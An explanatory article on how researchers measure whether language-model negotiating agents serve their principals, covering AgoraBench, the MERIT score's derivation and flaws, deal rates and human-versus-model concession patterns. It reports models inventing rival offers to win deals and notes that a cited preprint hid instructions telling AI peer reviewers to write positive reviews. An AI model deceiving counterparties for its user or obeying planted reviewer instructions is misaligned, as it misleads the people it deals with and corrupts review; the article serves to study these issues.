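# Do language models negotiate as people want them to? The evidence and how it is measured

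## What does it mean for a language model to negotiate against human preferences?

A negotiating agent is a language model that bargains for someone else. It reads the other side's messages, writes replies, makes offers and decides when to accept. The person or firm it acts for is the principal, and the other side, human or model, is the counterparty. Walmart already uses an agent from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). On the Chinese resale platform Xianyu, an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers. When both sides use agents, two models can settle a price before any person reads the exchange.

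Whether language models negotiate as people would want is a newer question. The phrase now used for it comes from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of simulated markets called BargainArena. Its abstract says that language models often show strategies "misaligned with human preferences". The revised version, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), renamed the markets AgoraBench and says instead that the models' strategies "often diverge from human preferences". Neither wording specifies whose preferences these are or what they concern. A buyer might care about the price, about getting one particular camera, or about not having the model lie for them.

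### How an experiment runs

The experimenter writes prompts for two models, a seller and a buyer, and neither sees the other's prompt. The seller's prompt contains the item's cost to the seller, the asking price and an instruction to sell for as much as possible. The buyer's prompt contains the item's features and the most the buyer may spend.

In AgoraBench, the buyer opens with a stock line about wanting one of nine products, such as a camera, drone or bag. The seller names an asking price, and the two then take turns. Each turn has a Thought, which is reasoning hidden from the other side, a Talk, which is the message, and an Action. The Action is one of five formal moves: the buyer proposes a price, the seller proposes a price, or either side rejects, accepts or quits. Because offers are formal moves, the researchers don't have to guess whether a friendly message was an offer. Oh and colleagues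 score an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal, as zero. They run every pairing ten times in each market and average the results, because the same two prompts can produce quite different conversations.

Other studies change parts of this setup. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drops the formal moves and lets the agents talk freely. After each round, another model, GPT-4o, extracts the latest price and judges whether the buyer has accepted, rejected or wants to continue. The researchers stop any conversation still going after 30 rounds and count it as a rejection. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the counterparty with a program and uses a language model only to put the program's moves into words. The researchers know the program's price limit, urgency and rule for accepting offers, but the agent does not. This makes the negotiation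 somewhat less realistic, but when one agent does worse than another against the same programmed seller, the researchers can attribute the difference to the agent.

In almost all of these experiments, the principal is a number and a few lines of instruction rather than an actual shopper, and the experimenter made up both.

### One camera, three numbers

The example from here on is one of the AgoraBench cameras. It costs the seller $400, and the seller asks $550. The buyer would pay up to $500, which is the buyer's willingness to pay (WTP).

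The bargaining zone is the range of prices between the seller's cost and the buyer's willingness to pay (WTP), here $400 to $500. Any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal. The asking price is above the zone because Oh and colleagues deliberately set every opening ask higher than the buyer's WTP. A buyer that accepts the opening ask always loses money, so it has to haggle to avoid a loss.

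Surplus is the gain from a deal compared with no deal. At a price *p*, the buyer's surplus is 500 − *p* and the seller's is *p* − 400. If they don't reach a deal, both get zero.

| Outcome | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $450 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Deal at $480 | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| Deal at $510 | −$10 | $110 | $100 |
| Impasse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At $450 the two sides split the gain evenly. At $510 the buyer loses $10, because the item is worth only $500 to it, and would be better off with no deal.

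The total surplus, though, is $100 at every price. When only the price is negotiable, bargaining divides a fixed sum, so a researcher who looked only at total surplus would rate the $510 deal as highly as the $450 one. The total can change when other terms are negotiable too. In Liang and Xu's study, models bargained over both a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the state of demand. A badly chosen quantity in that setting reduces the gain for everyone.

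A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the counterparty's position. A seller that lowers its price from $550 to $515, for example, has conceded $35. An anchor is an early number, usually the first offer, that pulls the final terms towards it. Oh and colleagues tested for anchoring with the same camera by lowering the opening ask from $550 to $520. The average price that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro paid as a buyer fell from $444.60 to $432.10, although nothing about the camera had changed.

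### Four meanings of "misaligned"

People who read the negotiation may judge it worse than another one. Oh and colleagues asked crowd workers to read pairs of transcripts and choose the better one from the buyer's point of view, then fitted a score, MERIT (HAMBA in the 2025 version), to those choices. These are onlookers' preferences, since the readers were not buying anything and had no money at stake.

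A different complaint is that the model bargains unlike people. Testing this requires records of human bargaining for comparison. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), for instance, active listening and empathetic probing made up 30% of the strategies people used, but under 5% of those used by each model tested. Such a difference is not necessarily a fault, since people bargain badly too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people made concessions out of fairness, while models traded cautiously and accepted most offers, and warns that figures such as total surplus can hide such differences.

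A model may also get its principal less than was available, which can be calculated without human judges or human transcripts. Liang and Xu argue that this is the standard that matters to firms, which care whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, not whether they bargain like humans. But "available" is ambiguous, and the benchmark chosen can determine whether an agent looks competent. It could mean the whole bargaining zone, the most this particular seller would have given up, or what an ideal bargainer would have obtained. Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's surplus by the width of the zone and also compare it with the best policy they can compute against their programmed counterparty. Liang and Xu compare their models with an equilibrium from game theory.

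Finally, the agent may pursue something its own user did not want. The preferences in this case belong to one person, and somebody has to find out what they are. Giving the agent a number in its prompt skips that step, and the number may be the wrong one. Oh and colleagues treat the buyer's figure as willingness to pay, the most the item is worth to the buyer, but the prompt calls it a budget, the most the buyer can spend. Someone with a $500 budget who thinks a camera is worth $470 loses $10 by buying it for $480. Experiments with real users are rare. In one, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

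A negotiation over a single camera can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Oh and colleagues print one such negotiation in full, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini buying and Gemini 1.5 Pro selling. The buyer offered $480, and the seller came down to $515. The buyer then lowered its offer to $475, and lowered it again to $450 after the seller had reached $500. The seller refused, the buyer went back to $480, and the seller accepted.

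This exchange is a poor imitation of human bargaining. People's offers normally move towards the other side, and Oh and colleagues list the exchange among the models' irrational concessions. Yet the buyer paid $70 less than the asking price and stayed within its limit, so a reader shown only the outcome might well approve. The buyer kept only $20 of the $100 between the seller's floor and its own limit, but the seller had refused a better price for the buyer. The seller's private reasoning shows that it turned down $450 because it mistakenly thought this was below its cost, although it had started with a floor of $400. The exchange also had no user whose preferences could be compared with the result.

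Suppose instead that the buyer opens at $420, moves up to $440 and closes at $450, after falsely claiming that a shop across town has the same camera for $430. The offers rise in an orderly way and the buyer gets half the surplus. But the agent has lied on behalf of a user who might not have lied to save $30, and a reader of the transcript can't tell. *LLM Rationalis?* found that some models invent outside offers, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all. In most of the AgoraBench markets, the prompt allows both agents to be deceptive, so an agent that lies there is acting within its instructions, even if a real customer would have objected.

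The opposite case is a courteous, human-like exchange in which the buyer gives way a little at a time and pays $495, keeping $5. The user may be happy with that. In an earlier Anthropic marketplace, Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice, according to Mint's report *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent got a good price.

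Once these standards are separated, the original claim seems to combine several findings. Each may point to a real problem, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. When the 2025 paper describes a "common misalignment" with human preferences, Oh and colleagues refer readers to their survey. That survey tested whether a scoring formula could predict which of two negotiations people would choose, using only transcripts from language models. The formula predicted those choices better than profit alone did, but the survey did not compare models with people. The evidence that models bargain strangely comes instead from observed behaviour, such as the backward offers above, which the researchers saw mainly in smaller models. The score also rises as the buyer's price falls, so it partly reflects value for the principal.

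### Why deal rate cannot settle it

The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, is the easiest measure to calculate in these experiments. It counts a camera sale the same whether the price is $410, $480 or $510, whether or not the deal relied on an invented rival shop, and whether or not the user still wanted the camera. Zhu and colleagues report deal rates but caution that these rates do not directly reflect an agent's ability to negotiate.

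An agent can reach a deal nearly every time without any negotiating skill. An impasse yields zero, so an agent's average surplus is its deal rate multiplied by its average surplus per deal, and the deal rate hardly varies among recent models. When Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, all but GPT-4o-mini closed more than 93% of the negotiations in which a bargaining zone existed. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate of any model, 99.9%, and kept 52% of the zone on average. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and kept 69%. A mechanical rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer also closed 99.9%, but kept 39%.

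A lower deal rate can accompany a better result. As a buyer in AgoraBench's single-product markets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 99.8% of its negotiations when it chose its own offers and gained about $6 per attempt. When Oh and colleagues made it follow a fixed schedule of offers starting at half its budget, it closed only 67.1% but gained about $41 per attempt, with every impasse counted as zero. The same schedule hurt DeepSeek-v3.2, cutting its deal rate from 100% to 12.2% and its gain from about $14 to about $6. Judged by deal rate alone, the schedule would look like a failure for both models, even though it increased Sonnet 4.5's gain.

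Reaching a deal can sometimes be a failure. The lowest budget that Zhu and colleagues gave their buyers was 80% of the seller's cost, which for the camera would mean a buyer with $320 facing a seller who paid $400. No price suits both, so they should end without a deal. Agents can also sign a bad deal when a good one exists. In Liang and Xu's experiments, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement, but the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations.

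Some researchers now count such cases separately. Zhang and colleagues record how often an agent agrees when no deal would be acceptable to both sides, and *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) has one rate for deals above the buyer's budget and another for deals below the seller's cost. These measures count the $510 camera as an error, but not the same camera at $499.

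## How are people's judgements of a negotiation turned into a score?

MERIT, the score that Oh and colleagues fitted to their survey, gives every deal a number based on the price and on how close the item is to the one the buyer wanted. A count of bad deals, by contrast, puts the camera at $499 in the same class as the camera at $450, although almost any buyer would prefer the cheaper one.

### What goes into the score

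Consumer surplus, or CS, is the share of the bargaining zone that the buyer keeps:

CS = (budget − price) ÷ (budget − cost)

A buyer's CS is 1 if they pay only the seller's cost, 0 if they pay their whole budget, and negative if they pay more than that. The camera from the previous section costs the seller $400 and the buyer's budget is $500, so a price of $450 gives a CS of 0.5.

Negotiation power, or NP, measures how far the price fell from the seller's opening ask, as a share of how far it could have fallen:

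NP = (asking price − price) ÷ (asking price − cost)

The seller of that camera asked $550. It could have lowered its price by up to $150 without making a loss. The actual reduction was $100, which gives 100/150, or 0.67.

The acquisition ratio (AR) measures how similar the item bought is to the item wanted. Oh and colleagues calculate it with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Buying the wanted item gives an AR of 1. A buyer who wanted a DSLR camera gets 0.7783 for a digital camera, 0.5867 for an action camera and 0.5748 for a film camera. In markets with only one product, AR is always 1.

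MERIT is the weighted sum:

MERIT = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR

The weights add up to 3, the score for getting exactly the wanted item at the seller's cost. The $450 camera scores 0.51 for CS, 0.59 for NP and 1.10 for AR, or about 2.20 in total.

When several products are for sale, MERIT can rank a less profitable deal higher. In one of the AgoraBench markets, a buyer with $550 wants a DSLR. The seller paid $500 for it and asks $750, and also has a digital camera that cost $400 and is priced at $550. The buyer might be able to get the DSLR for $540 or the digital camera for $480.

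| Deal | Budget minus price | CS | NP | AR | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLR at $540 | $10 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Digital camera at $480 | $70 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.74 |

Profit is $60 higher for the digital camera, but MERIT scores the DSLR higher. MERIT's ranking seems sensible, because the $70 profit on the digital camera is probably too high. AgoraBench gives the buyer one budget for all four cameras, so this profit is calculated as if the digital camera were worth $550 to the buyer, as much as the DSLR the buyer wants. If the digital camera were worth only $480, buying it at that price would bring no surplus. AR stands in for what each camera is worth to the buyer, which AgoraBench doesn't specify.

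Similarity between descriptions is a rough measure of whether a buyer would accept one item in place of another. For a buyer who wants a flagship smartphone, AgoraBench gives a budget phone a higher AR (0.7746) than a gaming phone (0.7399), though many people would probably rank them the other way round. The values also cover a narrow range. The worst substitute in the benchmark, a sparkling wine for someone who wanted a premium wine, still gets 0.5618.

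The DSLR wins in the example mainly because of NP, which adds 0.33 to its score because the seller opened at $750. Its advantage in AR adds about 0.24, slightly less than the 0.27 it loses on CS. Had the seller opened at $570 and still sold the DSLR for $540, its score would have been about 1.69 and the digital camera would have come out ahead, even though the buyer would have paid the same price for the same DSLR. Some people enjoy a large discount for its own sake, so this isn't necessarily a mistake in a measure of what people like, but it means a seller can raise the buyer's score by starting with a more inflated price.

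### Where the weights come from

Oh and colleagues ran their survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 20 people for each of AgoraBench's nine products, 180 in all. Each person read 20 pairs of negotiations over one kind of product. For each pair, they judged which negotiation was more favourable from the buyer's perspective, which was closer to a real buying decision, and which had the better strategy.

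In the first ten pairs, both negotiations were over the item the buyer wanted, so they differed mostly in price and conversation. In the other ten, the two negotiations were over different items, and the reader had to weigh the price against the product. In one printed pair from the first group, both negotiations are over the DSLR camera. In one transcript, the buyer offers $450, says it can't go above $500, and pays $500. In the other, the buyer starts at $400 and pays $450.

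The researchers used easy choices of this kind to catch people who weren't paying attention. For each of the first ten pairs, they expected an attentive reader to give a particular answer when asked which negotiation was more favourable. They kept only people who gave the expected answer at least seven times. Someone clicking at random would pass about 17% of the time, so the check removes most careless answers but not all.

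The filter may also have removed some real disagreement, because it used the same question that was supposed to reveal people's preferences. If the expected answer was the lower price, as the printed pair suggests, the filter dropped people who didn't reliably choose it. A score that rises as the price falls would do well among the people who remained.

Low pay is another reason for caution. Each survey paid $1.45, and the researchers expected it to take ten minutes, or $8.70 an hour. It took 26.1 minutes on average, so people earned $3.33 an hour, less than half the US federal minimum wage. Both printed transcripts end with a summary line giving the final price and the product. Someone who wanted to get through 40 transcripts quickly could have answered from those lines alone, which contain the same information that MERIT uses.

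To turn the choices into weights, Oh and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for estimating scores from comparisons between pairs. For each pair they subtracted the CS, NP and AR of one negotiation from those of the other. They then assumed that the chance of a person preferring negotiation 1 is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−*s*), where *s* = α × (difference in CS) + β × (difference in NP) + γ × (difference in AR)

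If the two negotiations are equal on all three, *s* is 0 and the chance is 50%. As *s* grows, the chance approaches 100%. The researchers pooled the choices for all nine products, found the α, β and γ that made those choices most likely, and rescaled them to add up to 3.

The rescaling doesn't change which negotiation the formula favours, but it removes the information about how strong that preference is. The DSLR in the example scores 0.30 higher than the digital camera, but readers can't tell from the published weights whether 55 or 75 people in a hundred would choose it.

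The three weights are close to each other, but this is only weak evidence that people care about surplus, discounts and product fit about equally, because much of the survey can't separate surplus from discount. When two people buy the same item from the same opening price, a lower price raises CS and NP together in a fixed ratio. For the camera, every 0.30 of CS comes with 0.20 of NP. Half of the survey's pairs are of this kind. They show that people like lower prices, but within one product they can't show whether the surplus or the discount is the reason. The ratio differs a little between products, and the pairs with different items help more, but the split between 1.0139 and 0.8812 is probably less certain than four decimal places imply.

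The raters also apparently didn't know the seller's cost, which is in the denominator of both CS and NP. The inventory in the printed camera example lists prices and features but not what each camera cost the seller. The cost only changes the scale when deals are for the same product, but when the products differ, it can change which deal MERIT ranks higher, even though MERIT is meant to capture the raters' choices.

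### How well does it predict people's choices?

Oh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.80 for the full MERIT score and 0.68 for profit alone. The AUC is the chance that the score favours negotiation 1 more strongly in a random pair where the rater chose negotiation 1 than in a random pair where the rater chose negotiation 2. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, so MERIT predicts raters' choices clearly better than profit does but is still well short of perfect.

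The 0.80 was probably measured on the same choices that the researchers used to fit the weights, since they describe pooling all the products and don't mention setting any choices aside for testing. With only three weights and up to 3,600 choices, overfitting should be small, and the figure might be about as high for new raters reading similar transcripts. Nobody has shown that it would be as high for negotiations over a car, a salary or a supply contract.

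MERIT and profit always rank two deals over the same item the same way, as the next part of this section shows, so MERIT's improvement over profit can only come from pairs with different items or from putting products on a common scale. A $10 saving is trivial on an $800 phone and large on a $30 cup, and MERIT reflects that difference, unlike a raw dollar figure. The survey therefore supports the fairly modest claim that people care about which product the buyer gets and judge savings relative to what was possible.

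The 2025 version mentions only twenty participants and no attention check, but its three weights match the 2026 ones exactly, so the later text is probably a fuller account of the same survey. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists the first 2025 preprint among papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to write a positive review. Those instructions have no bearing on the raters' answers.

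### Why an impasse is the weak point

For one product in one scenario, the budget, the cost and the asking price are all fixed. As the price rises, CS and NP fall in a straight line and AR stays the same, so MERIT ranks deals exactly as profit does. For the $400 camera, each extra $10 in price lowers the score by about 0.16.

| Outcome | Buyer's surplus | CS | NP | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $410 | $90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 2.84 |
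| Deal at $450 | $50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| Deal at $480 | $20 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.72 |
| Deal at $500 | $0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.40 |
| Deal at $550 | −$50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Impasse | $0 | – | – | 0 |

The last three rows show the problem with MERIT. A buyer who pays $500 for a camera worth $500 is as well off as one who walks away, but MERIT gives the first buyer 1.40 and the second 0. Applied as written, the formula even gives 0.60 to a buyer who accepts the seller's opening price and loses $50.

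Oh and colleagues explain the score of zero for no deal as the opportunity cost of failing to agree, and note that economists usually make the same assumption. But economists apply it to surplus, where a deal at the buyer's limit is also worth zero. On MERIT's scale, by contrast, any deal for the wanted item earns 1.1049 from AR before price is counted, and even the poorest substitute in the benchmark earns about 0.62.

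The survey can't show how an impasse should score relative to a deal. The researchers describe the pairs as negotiations with a product and a price, so the raters apparently never compared a deal with a walkout. The fitting method can't supply that comparison, because it uses only differences between two negotiations. Adding 1 to every deal's score, or subtracting 1, would leave every prediction unchanged. The bonus for reaching any deal therefore comes from where the researchers set zero, not from people's preferences.

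Oh and colleagues treat the buyer's $550 budget as willingness to pay, which makes a deal at that price equal to an impasse. The bonus could be defended on the grounds that the camera may be worth more than $550 to the buyer, whom the prompt describes as eager to buy a DSLR. A deal at the limit should then score higher than an impasse, and AR may capture some of the extra value. But to make this defence, they would need a separate figure for what the camera is worth to the buyer.

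The bonus changes what a good negotiator ought to do. Suppose the seller offers the $400 camera at $480, and the buyer can either accept or hold out for $450 at the risk of losing the deal. Accepting brings a surplus of $20 and holding out might bring $50, so a buyer who wants to maximise surplus should hold out if the chance of success is better than 40%. The MERIT scores for the same two deals are 1.72 and 2.20, so a buyer who wants to maximise MERIT should hold out only if the chance is better than 78%. For any chance in between, the MERIT-maximising buyer accepts the $480 and earns less surplus on average than by holding out. This matters more when agents receive the formula as an instruction, which Oh and colleagues also tried.

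The same conflict appears in the results. When GPT-5.1 had to follow the fixed schedule of offers described earlier, it reached a deal in only 50.4% of single-product negotiations. Its average gain per attempt still rose slightly, from $22.50 to $25.10, but its MERIT score fell from 1.849 to 1.423. This difference may come partly from the mix of products, because dollar averages depend mostly on phones and drones, while MERIT weights a cup and a phone equally. But the schedule raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's MERIT score from 1.457 to 1.856, because the gain in surplus was large enough to make up for the lost deals.

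Oh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that an agent can raise its deal rate by conceding too much, or get low prices by often failing to agree, and that a single score may hide the difference. They therefore published the deal rate, average price and average profit alongside MERIT for three of the newer models. They also had a language model, Gemma 3 27B, choose between pairs of transcripts. That check is less independent than it sounds, because the model received a shortened version of the survey's question. The sample prompt also includes the seller's private thoughts, which the survey's printed transcripts omit. The raw figures are a better answer to the objection because they let a reader see when MERIT and profit diverge, although they don't fix the score.

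### How models score in the nine markets

AgoraBench has five kinds of market. In the plain one, which Oh and colleagues call vanilla, the buyer and seller haggle over one product. In the deceptive market, they may also mislead each other. The other three build on the deceptive market: the seller has a monopoly, the buyer can pay in instalments, or the buyer starts with a poor opinion of the seller. Every market except vanilla also has a version with four similar products on sale, making nine markets in total. With nine products and ten runs of each in each market, a model's single-product score is an average over 450 negotiations and its multi-product score an average over 360.

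The researchers first used these markets to test whether models react to changed circumstances roughly as people would, and on the whole the models did. A monopoly lowered buyers' scores by about 0.10 with one product and 0.13 with several, and made deals less common. With one product, instalments often led to more deals but at worse prices for the buyer. A poor opinion of the seller led to fewer deals, especially when there was nothing else to buy.

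Allowing deception raised buyers' scores by 0.10 on average and the deal rate by 10.62 percentage points. MERIT has no term for honesty, so buying a camera for $450 scores 2.20 whether or not the buyer made up a rival shop to get that price. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that testing and tuning agents under these rules could teach them to lie to achieve their goals.

The first models tested are now mainly of historical interest. Bargaining with a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, GPT-4o scored 1.127 with one product and 1.045 with several. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on both, at 1.248 and 1.119. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.354 and 1.638. There was no consistent link between a model's size and its score.

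These early figures are also unstable. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.708 in the single-product markets in the 2025 version and 1.354 in the 2026 version, while its deal rate fell from 96.7% to 76.0%. Dividing each score by its deal rate gives about 1.77 and 1.78 per completed deal, so almost the whole drop comes from additional impasses rather than worse deals.

The newer models, mostly from late 2025, were buyers negotiating with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the seller. The scores below are for buyers given an ordinary prompt that asks them to reason before they act, without help from MERIT. The two gpt-oss models are OpenAI's openly available models.

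| Buyer | One product | Several products |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.870 | 1.856 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.849 | 1.950 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1.675 | 1.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.457 | 1.560 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.325 | 0.986 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.318 | 1.268 |

Turning on GPT-5.1's reasoning mode raised its scores to 1.999 and 2.055. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek-v3.2, which scored 1.648 and 1.632.

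The prices of the nine wanted products provide reference points for interpreting these numbers. In the single-product markets, a buyer that always paid its entire budget, and so gained nothing, would score about 1.32, while one that always split the bargaining zone evenly would score about 2.16. Even the best models in the table did worse than an even split. GPT-5.1 kept roughly 30% of the zone, DeepSeek-v3.2 about 20% and Sonnet 4.5 about 8%. Dividing their average gains in dollars by the average zone of about $77 gives nearly the same shares.

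The reference points also show how much the impasse rule matters. GPT-4o scored 1.127, while a buyer that pays its whole budget every time scores 1.32, so by this measure GPT-4o would have done better not to negotiate over the price.

The older and newer models can't be compared well, because a buyer's score depends partly on the seller and the sellers were different. Oh and colleagues describe Gemini 1.5 Pro as a patient seller and DeepSeek-v3.2 as an impatient one that tends to end the conversation abruptly. In the earlier tests, most models also reached more deals with a seller from their own model family.

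### What a low score means

A low MERIT score can come from a high price, frequent impasses or buying the wrong thing. Sonnet 4.5 closed nearly all of its single-product negotiations, so its problem was paying too much. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.354 because its deals were decent but about a quarter of its negotiations ended in a walkout. A principal would want Sonnet 4.5 to hold out longer and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give way sooner.

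Going by the survey, a low score means that people would probably have preferred a different outcome for the buyer. This is a weak sense of misalignment, because people prefer a camera at $420 to the same camera at $450, so it applies to every negotiator, human or model, who fails to get the lowest possible price. The baselines in AgoraBench are all other ways of running a model, not people. A person bargaining with the same impatient seller might score 2.3 or 1.5. Without a human score for comparison, the results show that models have room to improve, but they don't show that people would do better.

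The claim is also limited because the raters were only onlookers. A real buyer might care more about finishing quickly or keeping on good terms with the seller, and might value a particular lens far more than the similarity of two product descriptions suggests. Oh and colleagues list other limits. MERIT covers only the buyer's side, so it leaves out things a seller cares about, such as unsold stock. The markets don't reflect differences in regulation or bargaining culture, and the agents can't look up what the same product costs elsewhere.

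The formula uses only the item, the final price and numbers fixed before the conversation started. The GPT-4o-mini buyer whose offers went backwards gets 1.72 for its $480 camera, and a buyer who had moved up steadily from $420 and settled at the same price would get the same score.

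## Do language models bargain the way people do?

Researchers have to measure how offers change during a negotiation to distinguish a buyer who steadily raises their offers from one whose offers go up and down. They can then compare those changes with records of people bargaining.

### A curve through the offers

*LLM Rationalis?* compares how language models and people bargain over the price of a house. The seller asks $240,000 but will accept $225,000, and the buyer will pay up to $235,000, so the bargaining zone is $10,000 wide. The human negotiations came from an earlier study by Mourad Heddaya and colleagues. Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) were given instructions similar to those people received, and each model negotiated against itself 100 times.

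They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer = *d* + *b* × tanh(*a* × turn − *c*)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A buyer's curve therefore rises from about *d* − *b* to about *d* + *b*. The larger *a* is, the more abruptly the buyer concedes, and *c* determines when. An older approach uses a power law, in which a negotiator concedes faster and faster or slower and slower. The tanh curve can also describe someone who holds firm, gives way, then holds firm again.

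Two invented buyers for the $400 camera show how this works. Both go from $420 to $460 in six offers, with *d* at $440.

| Buyer | *a* | *b* | Offers | Steepest concession | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1.0 | 20 | $420, $422, $431, $449, $458, $460 | $20 per turn | 0.78 |
| Gradual | 0.3 | 31.5 | $420, $427, $435, $445, $453, $460 | $9 per turn | 0.27 |

The steepest concession is *a* × *b*, the slope at the middle of the curve. Burstiness, written τ, is the same product after the researchers rescale *a* and *b* to run from 0 to 1:

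τ = scaled |*a*| × scaled *b*

The smallest and largest values across all the negotiations set the two ends of the scale, so one extreme negotiation can shift everybody's burstiness.

The Concession-Rigidity Index, or CRI, measures how much of the negotiation falls outside the rapid middle part of the curve:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|*a*| × *T*)

*T* is the number of rounds, and 1.32 ÷ |*a*| is the number of turns between the two bends of the S-shaped curve. The sudden buyer makes most of its concession within 1.3 of its six turns and has a CRI of 0.78. The gradual buyer's bends are 4.4 turns apart.

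These measures are based on very few offers. The human negotiations averaged about 5.6 rounds, and many different four-parameter curves can closely fit so few points.

The paper defines the CRI both by the formula and as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede, and these definitions can contradict each other. A buyer that offers $450 and never moves is completely rigid by the second definition. But its offers form a flat line, so *a* can't be determined from them. If the fitting procedure settles on a small *a*, the formula gives a CRI near zero, which means complete flexibility.

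### What the house sales showed

| Negotiator | Median price | Buyer's τ | Buyer's CRI | Seller's τ | Seller's CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

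People typically settled in the middle of the zone, while the models settled closer to the seller's minimum. Models playing the seller conceded at about the same pace as human sellers, so most of the difference in the curves comes from the buyers.

The paper interprets GPT-4.1-mini's CRI of 0.008 as over-compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the prices. This buyer's offers centred on $225,000, as did its deals, so it probably offered the seller's minimum early and stayed there. That price gives the buyer the whole bargaining zone, which is the opposite of giving in.

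In this experiment, a human-like pattern of concessions did not indicate a good result. GPT-4o-mini's sellers came closest to the human figures, with a burstiness of 0.51 and a CRI of 0.74, but they typically sold at $225,000, which gained nothing for their principal. The buyers in those sales got the best possible price, though their concessions were much less human-like.

The prompts may explain some of the low prices. The paper prints buyer prompts from a follow-up test, and they give the buyer a "target price" of $225,000, which is also the seller's secret minimum. If the main experiment used the same target, the buyers who stuck to $225,000 were partly following instructions.

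The follow-up test gave the two sides different amounts of time pressure and better or worse alternatives. A buyer with other houses to choose from should pay less than one whose family needs to move at once. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano at or near $235,000 in all six. With o4-mini, the median price was $226,300 when the seller was in a strong position and $235,000 when the buyer was, the reverse of what should happen.

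Seemingly irrelevant changes to the prompt mattered more than the scenario. GPT-4.1-mini's median prices ranged from $230,000 to $233,800 when the prompt described the house and recent sales nearby, and fell to $225,000 in every scenario when it didn't. There are no human results for these scenarios, but the problem is clear without them, because a principal with a strong position wants the agent to use it.

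### What negotiators say

Experts can rate a single message from a model about as highly as one from a person. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) asked five experts to rate replies in existing human negotiations, some written by people and some by GPT-4. When the negotiators were dividing camping supplies, people's replies scored 3.38 out of 5 for strategy and GPT-4's scored 3.24, a difference that could be due to chance. In a simpler task about balls, hats and books, people scored clearly higher, at 4.39 against 4.04. GPT-4 was much worse at judging how people felt about the result, and its estimates of their satisfaction correlated with their own reports at only about 0.3.

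Researchers find larger differences, such as the gap in active listening mentioned earlier, when they count tactics over whole negotiations. In the house sales, an opening anchor followed by gradual concessions accounted for 18% of people's strategies, 34% of GPT-4o-mini's and 50% of GPT-4.1-nano's. o4-mini invented an outside offer 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%.

Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled these strategies after being prompted to act as a panel of four experts, and human reviewers then grouped the labels into 12 categories. Three people who checked a sample agreed with each other only moderately. The gap in active listening, 30% against under 5%, is probably too large for such labelling errors to explain, but the gap between 7% and 3% might not be. Either way, people also make up rival offers.

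Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, turned such counts into distances. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and form alliances through private messages, but their promises are not binding. The researchers took 1,000 rounds of messages from online games between people and had each model write a reply in place of one player.

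A judging model then marked which of eight tactics each side used: proposing game moves, giving reasons, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts. Each tactic scores 1 if present and 0 if absent, divided by the number of sentences. Averaging these scores over the 1,000 rounds gives a profile of eight numbers, *m* for each model and *h* for people.

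Li and colleagues announce three distances between these profiles, but their main text gives formulas for only two:

L2 distance = √(sum of (*m* − *h*)² over the eight tactics)

Cosine distance = 1 − (*m* · *h*) ÷ (length of *m* × length of *h*)

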